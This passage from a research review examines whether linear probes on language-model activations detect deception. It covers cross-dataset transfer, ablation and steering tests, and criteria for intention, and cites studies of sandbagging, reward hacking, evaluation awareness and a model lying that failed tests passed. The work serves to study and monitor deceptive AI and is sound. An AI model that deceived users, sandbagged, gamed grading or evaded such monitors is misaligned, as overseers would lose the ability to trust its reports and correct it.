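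Al Zami and colleagues compared layers more directly on Llama-3.3-70B. With the same training recipe, moving from layer 20 to layer 40 raised the AUROC on false denials of knowledge from 0.12 to 0.936, but lowered it on insider trading from 0.93 to 0.338. Someone who tested only one of these datasets would have chosen a layer that does badly on the other.

Yoo and Skapars also looked for a way to make a role-play probe transfer to sandbagging. They ran PCA on the role-play activations and kept the top 100 components. A probe trained on the sandbagging data within those components scored 0.869, so those components contained information about sandbagging. They then built a smaller set by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the role-play probe's score on labelled sandbagging examples. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With about 14 components, it scored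 0.832 on sandbagging examples that weren't used to choose the components.

That procedure needs labels from the target dataset, so it shows only that a transferable probe exists. To choose components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model, GPT-5-mini, read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast, and rate how well it would detect deception in other datasets. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two separate runs. Using only these components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Two of the components that helped on both datasets contrasted denial or deflection with giving details. The components that the original probe relied on most heavily did not transfer any better than the full activations.

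### Why transfer fails

A probe may fail on other datasets for at least three reasons. It may have learned cues specific to its own dataset, models may represent several kinds of deception separately, or a small model may lack the concept of deception altogether.

Small model size can't be the only reason probes fail to transfer, because transfer also fails in large models. Al Zami and colleagues trained ordinary probes on each of six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers scored below 0.5. But high same-dataset scores in small models don't prove that those models have the concept, since a cue such as the question's topic could produce them. To test whether small models lack the concept, researchers would have to train and test probes on data without such cues, in both a small model and a large one.

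The style experiment is direct evidence for cues, because the scores fell sharply while the kind of deception stayed the same. A probe that transfers well can still rely on a cue, since two datasets can share one. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from the difference between a model's average activations when playing deceptive characters and when playing honest ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, this direction averaged 0.916 in transfer, well above the ordinary probes. On 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer", it scored 0.721, while random directions scored up to 0.733.

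Ying and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind of true and false statement work on others. They used five types of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and two additional datasets. One contained "sycophantic" lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model was asked to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements counted as lies because they violated the user's expectation. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes for the five types mostly transferred to each other but scored only about 0.55 on the two additional datasets. The probe trained on the pretence dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Some inversion (a score below 0.5) is expected, because that dataset's labels reverse truth and falsehood.

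When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one of them. A shared direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly between pairs of datasets. But joint training can also succeed by adding unrelated directions, as Ying and colleagues point out. Suppose two kinds of lie have perpendicular directions, each with a separation of 4 and equal noise. The sum of the directions has a separation of 4/√2, or 2.83, on both kinds, for an AUROC of 0.98. With ten kinds, the AUROC would be 0.81. Ying and colleagues also removed the shared directions from the activations and found others that worked in one domain but were near chance elsewhere.

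In a stricter test, Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five datasets and tested them on the sixth, and the average score rose from 0.732 to 0.850. But more varied training data doesn't always help. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice on any of their four test datasets.

The explanations predict different results in these experiments:

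| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset cues | Keep the kind of deception, change the wording and format | The score falls sharply |
| Several kinds of deception | Match wording and format, train on all kinds but one | The omitted kind scores near chance, though its own probe does well |
| Concept missing in small models | Train and test on the same matched data in a small and a large model | Only the large model's probe does well |

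None of these studies ran all three on the same data. The evidence for cues is the strongest so far, and some separation between kinds of deception also seems likely.

### From small models to large ones

Small models are useful for finding flaws in a dataset. If a probe scores 0.99 on a model with 1 billion parameters, as it did for sandbagging, the label may depend on something simple that a larger model's probe could also use. Tests on small models can also show that a high held-out score doesn't guarantee transfer to other datasets. Sometimes the pattern of transfer is similar in larger models, as Ying and colleagues found when they compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

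The scores, the sign and the best layer don't carry over from one model to another. In the Gemma experiments, robustness to style rose and then fell with size, so extrapolating from the two smallest models would have given the wrong trend. Using the same relative depth in each model, as in the forum replication, doesn't guarantee a comparable layer. Results can also differ greatly between models of similar size. The direction built from role-played characters averaged 0.916 in transfer on Llama-3.3-70B but 0.453 on Qwen2.5-72B, where ordinary probes averaged 0.559. Training also affects the scores. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained as a chatbot.

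The model in the running example has about 1 billion parameters. The probe's AUROC of 0.68 on this model is no evidence for or against a similar signal in a model with 70 billion parameters, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment there. On their own model, they should first fix the layer, token and sign, then test the probe on deception elicited in a different way. If the probe keeps half its separation between the classes, its AUROC will be 0.59. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that from 0.5, they would need a second dataset as large as the first, with about 150 new transcripts of each class.

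## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that beats the text-only baselines and transfers to new datasets shows only that the activations contain information about the label. That information may not affect what the model does. Suppose an activation has two entries that are both higher before deceptive replies, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that relies on the second entry can score well, even though changing that entry would not change any reply. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the replies change.

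### Early demonstrations

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode information that is useless for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense using the networks' sentence representations. For one network, the probe was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 82.9 per cent for the same network trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

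Most of this information came from word embeddings that an earlier system had learned. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on a network of the same design fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, where chance is 50. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, studied how language models make verbs agree with their subjects and found that probing scores couldn't identify which words' activations held the information the models used.

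In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT to test directly whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe used from BERT's final activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how accurately BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before the removal was 94 per cent.

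| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
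| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information did no damage, although probes could detect it well. The last column matters most for grammatical relations, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions leaves only 30, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

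In this test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little. It may also use them in earlier layers, which this test didn't alter.

### Removing the probe's direction

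In the running example, the researchers would begin with a single direction:

1. Divide the probe's weights by their length to get a direction u of length 1.
2. Run each transcript through the model, and replace the activation a at the probe's layer and token with a − (a·u)u.
3. Let the model write its reply from the edited activation.
4. Compare how often it deceives with and without the edit.

The number a·u is the activation's position along u. The edit sets this position to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For instance, with u = (1, 0), (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The model may never normally produce a position of zero, in which case the average position is a safer replacement.

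Any edit can disrupt a model, so the researchers also need to make random edits for comparison and check that the replies remain coherent. Removing one random direction is too weak a control because, at a width of 2,048, it takes away only about 1/2,048 of the activation's squared length on average, and removing the probe's direction may take away much more. A fairer control moves each activation in a random direction by the same distance as the probe edit.

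If the model deceives as often as before, it may still be using the information, because it may have copies in other directions or at other tokens. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to track a state through a sequence of moves. They edited the model's record of the state, then disabled parts of the model to see which ones the edit worked through. Under one set of rules, disabling a single attention connection removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect. Under another, no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent, but disabling four connections together removed 69 per cent.

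Researchers can look for copies of the information by training a new probe after each removal, as Elazar and colleagues did, and by editing several tokens and layers at once. Removing more directions does more damage in itself, so the control has to remove an equal number of random directions.

A small training set makes a null result even less informative. The earlier difference-of-means probe was trained on 120 examples per class with a true separation of 2. Its weights are mostly error, so removing its direction would leave the model with nearly all the information. The best possible separation would fall only from 2 to 1.89, and the best possible AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91.

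The comparison of replies needs a large sample too. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the deception rate from 50 to 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 390 independent replies with the edit and 390 without it.

### A truth probe split into features

Even when removing a probe's direction changes the model's behaviour, the parts of the probe with the largest weights may not cause the change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma-2-9B. The model was told to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false.

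They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 50 features in the two rankings had 7 in common, compared with 0.15 expected by chance. They then removed different sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

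| Removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's scores | 17.6% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the most influence on the answer, by the second ranking | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features closest to the probe's weights made up 13.9 per cent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 per cent for the shared features, but removing the closest features changed half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the difference. A feature can match the weights closely and still contribute little to the score if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues took into account how active each feature was, 16 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction.

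On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the edit made the model more inclined to answer "False" without making it more honest. The changed answers therefore don't show that the direction controls deception.

Removing more features can also hide an effect. Removing 96 shared features changed 31 per cent of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10 per cent, because the additional features pushed the answer the other way.

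The weights may be arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted logistic regression probes with different penalties, all at least 98 per cent accurate on the training data. Only about 4 of the 30 most heavily weighted features were the same with no penalty as with the strongest one. The running example's probe is also a logistic regression, so its largest weights would be poor evidence of what the model uses. These results come from one layer of one model, and other probes may behave differently.

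### Adding the direction

The opposite intervention, steering, replaces the activation a with a + αu, where α sets the strength. The researchers apply this to transcripts that normally lead to honest replies and count how many now lead to deception. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it as evidence of whether it is necessary.

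A steering experiment also needs random vectors of the same length as a control, and subtracting the direction should have the opposite effect from adding it. A stricter control uses vectors built in the same way for unrelated tasks, because later layers may respond to any meaningful direction if the edit is large enough. When Shih and colleagues tried this, a Llama model responded selectively to the vector for the right task. A Qwen model responded to several structured vectors of the same length, so using only random vectors as a control would have made its response look more specific than it was.

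In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared decoding with steering on events in stories. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories. Another language model marked the main events and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world, with more than one label allowed. Probes at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than chance, but they beat classifiers trained on text embeddings only for the next event.

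The researchers then tried to steer two of the models towards or away from "social" events, the changes between characters. In OLMo, adding the probe's direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At twice the strength, adding it raised the share by 26 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 33. The control was a single random direction, which lowered the share at both strengths.

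The same method failed in Gemma, even though Gemma's probes predicted the next event's type better than OLMo's did. At high strengths, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced social events, and the text broke down, with every steered story degenerate at the two highest strengths. How well a probe predicts is therefore a poor guide to whether its direction will steer the model.

Steering OLMo also changed the shares of the other two event types, so the direction wasn't specific to social events. Jung and colleagues don't claim that the direction plays the same role when the model writes normally.

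### Forcing behaviour through an unused direction

Steering can work through a direction the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 2 before deceptive replies and 0 before honest ones, but later layers ignore it. The second entry is always 0, but raising it would make the model deceive more often. Something else causes the model's actual deception. Copying the whole activation from a deceptive transcript into an honest one changes (0, 0) to (2, 0), which has no effect. Copying only the part along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 changes (0, 0) to (1, 1), which raises the second entry and makes the model deceive more often.

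*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. The edit combines a direction that tracks the label but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but normally stays constant.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes using the copy of the whole activation as a reference, since it transfers only what the model itself computed. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, the other diagonal contributes (1, −1), which cancels the effect of (1, 1). A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

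They found large excesses of this kind in their experiments. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, one direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as copying the whole activation did. Training the direction to match the natural effect, instead of maximizing the change, removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether a dormant pathway explains the original case. An ordinary probe isn't trained to change the output, but researchers who try many steering strengths and keep the most effective one may similarly exaggerate the effect of the probe's direction.

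Shih and colleagues compared steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally in a model's activations. Their vectors made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They measured the natural change as the difference between activations on prompts that demonstrated the task correctly and on prompts with the answers shuffled. The effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as this change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of the natural change, the vectors had almost no effect.

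In the running example, the class means are 0.66 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. If steering works only at 20 times that distance, the direction can influence the reply, but there is no evidence that it normally does.

The state-tracking experiment provides better evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. The model wrote down the state after each move, and Shih and colleagues edited its internal record of one state without changing the text. If the model used this record, it would apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80 per cent of the time under one set of rules and 91 per cent under the other, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits with the same number of dimensions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit wasn't just forcing a particular answer.

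### Scores between groups and within them

A probe can separate two groups of prompts but reveal little about the model's behaviour within either group. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, which separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. The researchers then generated three outputs for each of 1,000 test prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each output expressed awareness of being tested.

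On individual prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted this rating. The correlation between them stayed below 0.19 at every layer. Their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, stayed below 0.04 nats (about 0.06 bits). In most models, random directions predicted the rating about as well as the probe did.

A probe can have a high AUROC for telling two groups of prompts apart even if its scores are unrelated to the model's behaviour within each group. Suppose test prompts score 2 standard deviations higher on average than ordinary ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Voiced awareness appears in the model's outputs for a random 6 per cent of the test prompts and none of the ordinary ones. Among the test prompts alone, the probe's AUROC for voiced awareness is 0.5. In an equal mixture of the two groups it is 0.72, because about half the pairs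 compare a test prompt with an ordinary one.

The low mutual information is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because at least 93.9 per cent of outputs in every model were rated 0, which leaves little to predict. In Nemotron, only about 5 of the 3,000 outputs were rated higher, so even a perfect probe could reach only about 0.014 nats. In Qwen3-32B, the best correlation, 0.19, corresponds to an AUROC about 0.24 from chance. That isn't negligible, but the best random correlation, 0.13, corresponds to an AUROC 0.17 from chance, so choosing the best layer could explain much of it.

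Steering towards the "test" side still raised the average rating, by about 0.2 points in Olmo3-32B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The strongest edits were about as large as the activations, so they may have forced the behaviour.

The researchers in the running example can check for this problem without editing any activations. In the earlier case of sales and coding transcripts, they can compute the AUROC separately for each topic. Scores near 0.5 would suggest that the 0.68 comes from the difference between topics. With 30 test transcripts per topic, each score would have a standard error of about 0.12. Scoring all 300 transcripts with nested cross-validation would reduce the standard error to about 0.05 at best.

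## What must be shown before speaking of an intention or a disposition

Suppose the probe in the running example has passed every test so far: it beats the text-only classifiers and works on new datasets, and editing its direction changes how often the model deceives. It might still be detecting something other than an intention to deceive. If the model deceives mostly when nobody will check its work, the probe could pass all of these tests by detecting an internal representation that the work will go unchecked. That representation helps cause the deception, but it is closer to a belief about the situation than to an intention.

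An intention is a state that commits a system to an outcome and guides its actions towards it. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. One can exist without the other. An honest person may plan a single lie to protect a surprise party, and a habitual exaggerator may exaggerate without planning to. To establish an intention, researchers have to show how a model's behaviour changes when its reasons change. They have to compare models to tie an internal signal to a disposition.

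### Testing an intention by guaranteeing the outcome

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, so anyone who intends an end must also settle on a way to achieve it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds this requirement into a formal test. Under this test, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

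In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Say the money is worth 10 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 2, so the fire leaves him 8 better off. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would leave the garage alone. He therefore intends to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire. He foresaw the loss of the car but didn't intend it. In general, the condition is

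expected utility of the chosen policy ≤ expected utility of an alternative, with the outcome fixed at what the chosen policy would cause

An agent can also have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, donating is worth 3 overall. If she could get one benefit without donating, keeping the money would be worth only 2, and she would still donate. If she could get two, keeping the money would be worth 4, and she would not donate. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would together change the agent's choice if they were guaranteed without the action. Any two of Alice's benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, which she does not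 intend because it belongs to no such set.

The test covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. The agent's beliefs matter too. Suppose Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. He caused the death he wanted, but he didn't intend to cause it that way.

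Because researchers rarely know a model's beliefs or utilities, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes what it does when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally whenever an outcome is fixed in this way and switches policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

They applied it to two agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. An agent trained only on such levels kept running to the end even with a coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route. On ordinary levels, both agents get the coin, so a probe that predicts "about to get the coin" could score equally well on both.

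The behavioural test needs controls. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. It kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead, so it wasn't reacting to just any fruit. In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably drew attention to what the instructions were for, but the test taken at face value would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

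In the running example, suppose the model often tells the user that its work passed a software test when it failed, apparently to get the work accepted. The researchers could add a sentence to the prompt saying that the user has already accepted the work regardless of the test result and, as a control, try another version saying that the user hasn't decided yet. If the model lies to get its work accepted, the first sentence should reduce the lying and the second shouldn't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rate of lying from 50 to 30 per cent, they would need about 93 independent replies to each version.

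The probe's score should change in the same way. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. The running example's probe reads the activation before the reply, so the researchers would also have to find the state at that point. The probe's score should fall when the work has already been accepted, whereas the score of a probe that detects "nobody will check" should not. Finally, the researchers could show the user the test result, which would block one way of getting the work accepted. A model that still intends to get its work accepted might then blame the test, and the probe's score should stay high.

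### Criteria for a belief, adapted to an intention

Philosophers have worked out standards of this kind mainly for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state matches the facts on questions where the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to a set of common facts, the accuracy of an earlier kind of truth probe fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

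Coherence means that the state stays the same when a statement is paraphrased, reverses when it is negated, and extends to combinations of statements. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". But a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as one that tracks truth. Uniformity means that one way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because a state that researchers had to read differently for every subject would be of little use to them.

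Use means that the model draws on the state as it would on a belief. This is harder to check for a belief than for a grammatical feature. Editing a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular should make it write "is" instead of "are", but the effect of a changed belief depends on what the model is trying to do. In one illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should make it recommend a newspaper instead.

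Herrmann and Levinstein discuss only belief, and intentions need a different version of each criterion. A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, while an intention can fail without being mistaken.

| Criterion | For a belief | For an intention to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Matches the facts where the model should know them | Predicts the deception that follows, unless something prevents it |
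| Coherence | Agrees across paraphrases and reverses under negation | Agrees across paraphrases and includes the steps that the deception requires |
| Uniformity | One readout works across subjects | One readout works across ways of deceiving |
| Use | Guides the output as a belief would | Guides the choice of means and weakens once the goal is met |

If the model sometimes intends to deceive and then doesn't, which is the exception in the first row, even a perfect detector of intentions will rank some honest transcripts as high as deceptive ones. If the intention is present in every deceptive transcript and in a share q of the honest ones, the detector's AUROC for the outcome is 1 − q/2. Abandoned intentions alone probably don't explain the score of 0.68, since 64 per cent of the honest transcripts would have to contain one.

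In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a shorter list of requirements for representations in language models. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. For example, a model might register a singular subject as plural and therefore write "are". The last requirement concerns the model's errors, so the 288 pairs that the probe in the running example ranked wrongly don't show that it is met, because they might all be the probe's mistakes.

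Researchers disagree about whether the last requirement, that a state be able to misrepresent, is needed. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, because any state that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false claim as true. Harding wanted misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, and leaves the requirement out. All three accounts agree that carrying information is not enough for a state to count as a representation, though some theories of representation require less than these accounts do.

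### Views that ask for less

According to informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that such theories explain why probes are relevant to mental representation. On the simplest version, a reliable AUROC above 0.5 would come close to showing that the activations represent the upcoming deception. But dark clouds carry information about rain and are not intentions, and an activation can likewise carry information about upcoming deception without being an intention to deceive.

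Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has an intention if ascribing one makes good sense of its behaviour. This is a weaker requirement, because no particular internal state has to correspond to the intention. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. They look inside language models because behavioural evidence is limited and access to the internals is unusually good.

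An interpretationist could say that the model intends to get its work accepted if it stops lying once the user has accepted it. That may well be reasonable, but it doesn't justify inferring the intention from the probe result. If behaviour determines whether the model has the intention, an AUROC of 0.68 is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing it. Someone who thinks that intentions come in degrees can say that a model has one to some extent, but still has to say which criteria it meets and how well.

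### Published claims about intent, plans and needs

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* concludes that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions capture deceptive "intent". Its main evidence comes from 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompt pairs, factual statements, tokens and layers. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC and the choice of statements for only 2.5 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 4.5 per cent. The paper argues that the probes must be detecting intent, because the prompts vary the intent while the statements vary the content.

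Changing the prompt changes the label, while each statement appears in both classes, so probes that only recognise the instruction would produce the same pattern. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The researchers supplied the responses, so the model made no choice that guaranteeing the outcome could have changed.

Some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than an unusual instruction. Probes trained on control prompts for harmless behaviour, such as joking or role-play, gave scores that clustered separately from those of the deception probes. But when the researchers tested the standard probe on ten datasets of the model's own responses, its AUROC averaged 0.689 and fell to 0.374 on one part of MASK. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company,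 and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. The paper suggests that the probe may be reacting to truth-telling where the role calls for a lie, which would not be an intention to deceive. The results support the narrower claim that the probes distinguish honest from dishonest instructions, and that the choice of instructions strongly affects how well the probes transfer.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. They trained a small transformer as a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens. After the model had written out its reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25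 per cent for guessing. The reasoning probably names the move, which would make the later prediction easier. Before the reasoning, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The 0.1 per cent baseline is too low because it treats the moves as independent, when routes often continue in the same direction.

To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced its activations with those from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the kind of token their probes read, did not affect the model's moves. Replacing them at every layer at once did, but only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Arghal and colleagues therefore leave open whether the model used the information.

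Their behavioural results come closer to showing an intention. The agent collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17 per cent of runs when they removed the door. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, because the agent mostly ignored the key when it no longer needed it to reach the goal. The key still attracted the agent somewhat, since 75 per cent of its inefficient moves went towards it.

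Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the agent's mistakes fitted its apparent beliefs, the issue in Louis's case. They decoded a map of the grid from the activations and found that, on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. But overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, perhaps because the decoded maps were blurry and the analysis reduced each position to a single square.

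Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, make more restrained claims, which they describe as "predictive rather than causal". An agent working on a long task sometimes needs to condense its history or retrieve something it has dropped. They had a language model mark such points among 72,912 decisions, and trained linear probes on activations from just before each action. They kept all decisions about the same question in one split. The probes' AUROC was 0.831 for condensing and 0.765 for retrieval, compared with 0.758 and 0.549 for a classifier given only metadata, such as context length.

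The labels record what an annotator thought the agent needed, not what it went on to do, so even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show an intention to condense. The probe is still useful. In the finished system, it uses activations from a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B to determine when to condense, even for agents built on other models, so the acting model's own activations don't have to contain the signal.

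### A disposition belongs to the model

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility concerns what would happen if something struck it. Likewise, a model can be disposed to deceive under pressure even while answering a harmless question. All 300 transcripts in the running example come from one model, whose dispositions are the same throughout. The label varies from transcript to transcript, so at most it marks the circumstances in which a disposition shows, not the disposition itself.

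The researchers could still use the transcripts to measure how often the model deceives. If they drew 300 independent prompts at random from some population, and the model deceived on 30 per cent of them, the 95 per cent interval for its deception rate on that population would be 25 to 35 per cent. But to claim that something in the activations reflects the tendency to deceive, they need models, or checkpoints saved during training, that differ in that tendency, because 300 prompts to one model count as only one observation of it.

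More prompts can't make up for missing models. Suppose the researchers want the average probe score for models of a certain kind. If the models' own averages vary with standard deviation τ, and scores within a model vary with standard deviation σ, then testing k models on n prompts each gives a standard error of

√(τ²/k + σ²/(kn))

If the standard deviation is τ = 0.5 between models and σ = 1 between prompts within a model, testing one model on 300 prompts gives a standard error of 0.50, nearly all of it from the choice of model. Testing ten models on 30 prompts each produces the same number of transcripts and reduces the standard error to 0.17.

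The number of models also limits what a comparison can show. With three deception-prone models and three honest ones, a score unrelated to deception would separate the two groups perfectly in the right direction by chance 1 time in 20. With five of each, it would do so 1 time in 252.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) made such a comparison in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data in which 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the examples showed reward hacking. Their monitor used linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features. They trained it only on the two extremes and then applied it to the mixtures.

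In all three families, the average score rose with the share of hacking data, though it levelled off in Qwen. By chance, four unseen mixtures from one family would fall into the right order 1 time in 24, so a similar trend in three families is probably not luck. This is the right kind of evidence for a disposition, because the models differ in a known way and the monitor was not trained on the mixtures.

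Differences in style between the training datasets could also explain the trend. The hacking examples and the ordinary ones came from different datasets, and the monitor was trained to identify which version of the model had produced an activation. If fine-tuning also left traces of each dataset's style, those traces would grow with that dataset's share of the training mixture. One could test this by fine-tuning models on the same hacking prompts with honest answers and checking that the score stays low. The monitor did agree fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of answers from the models trained on mixtures, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) between 0.76 and 0.95. But Wilhelm and colleagues used a single reward-hacking benchmark, and a disposition should also appear in other kinds of task.

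### Decoding choices from brain scans

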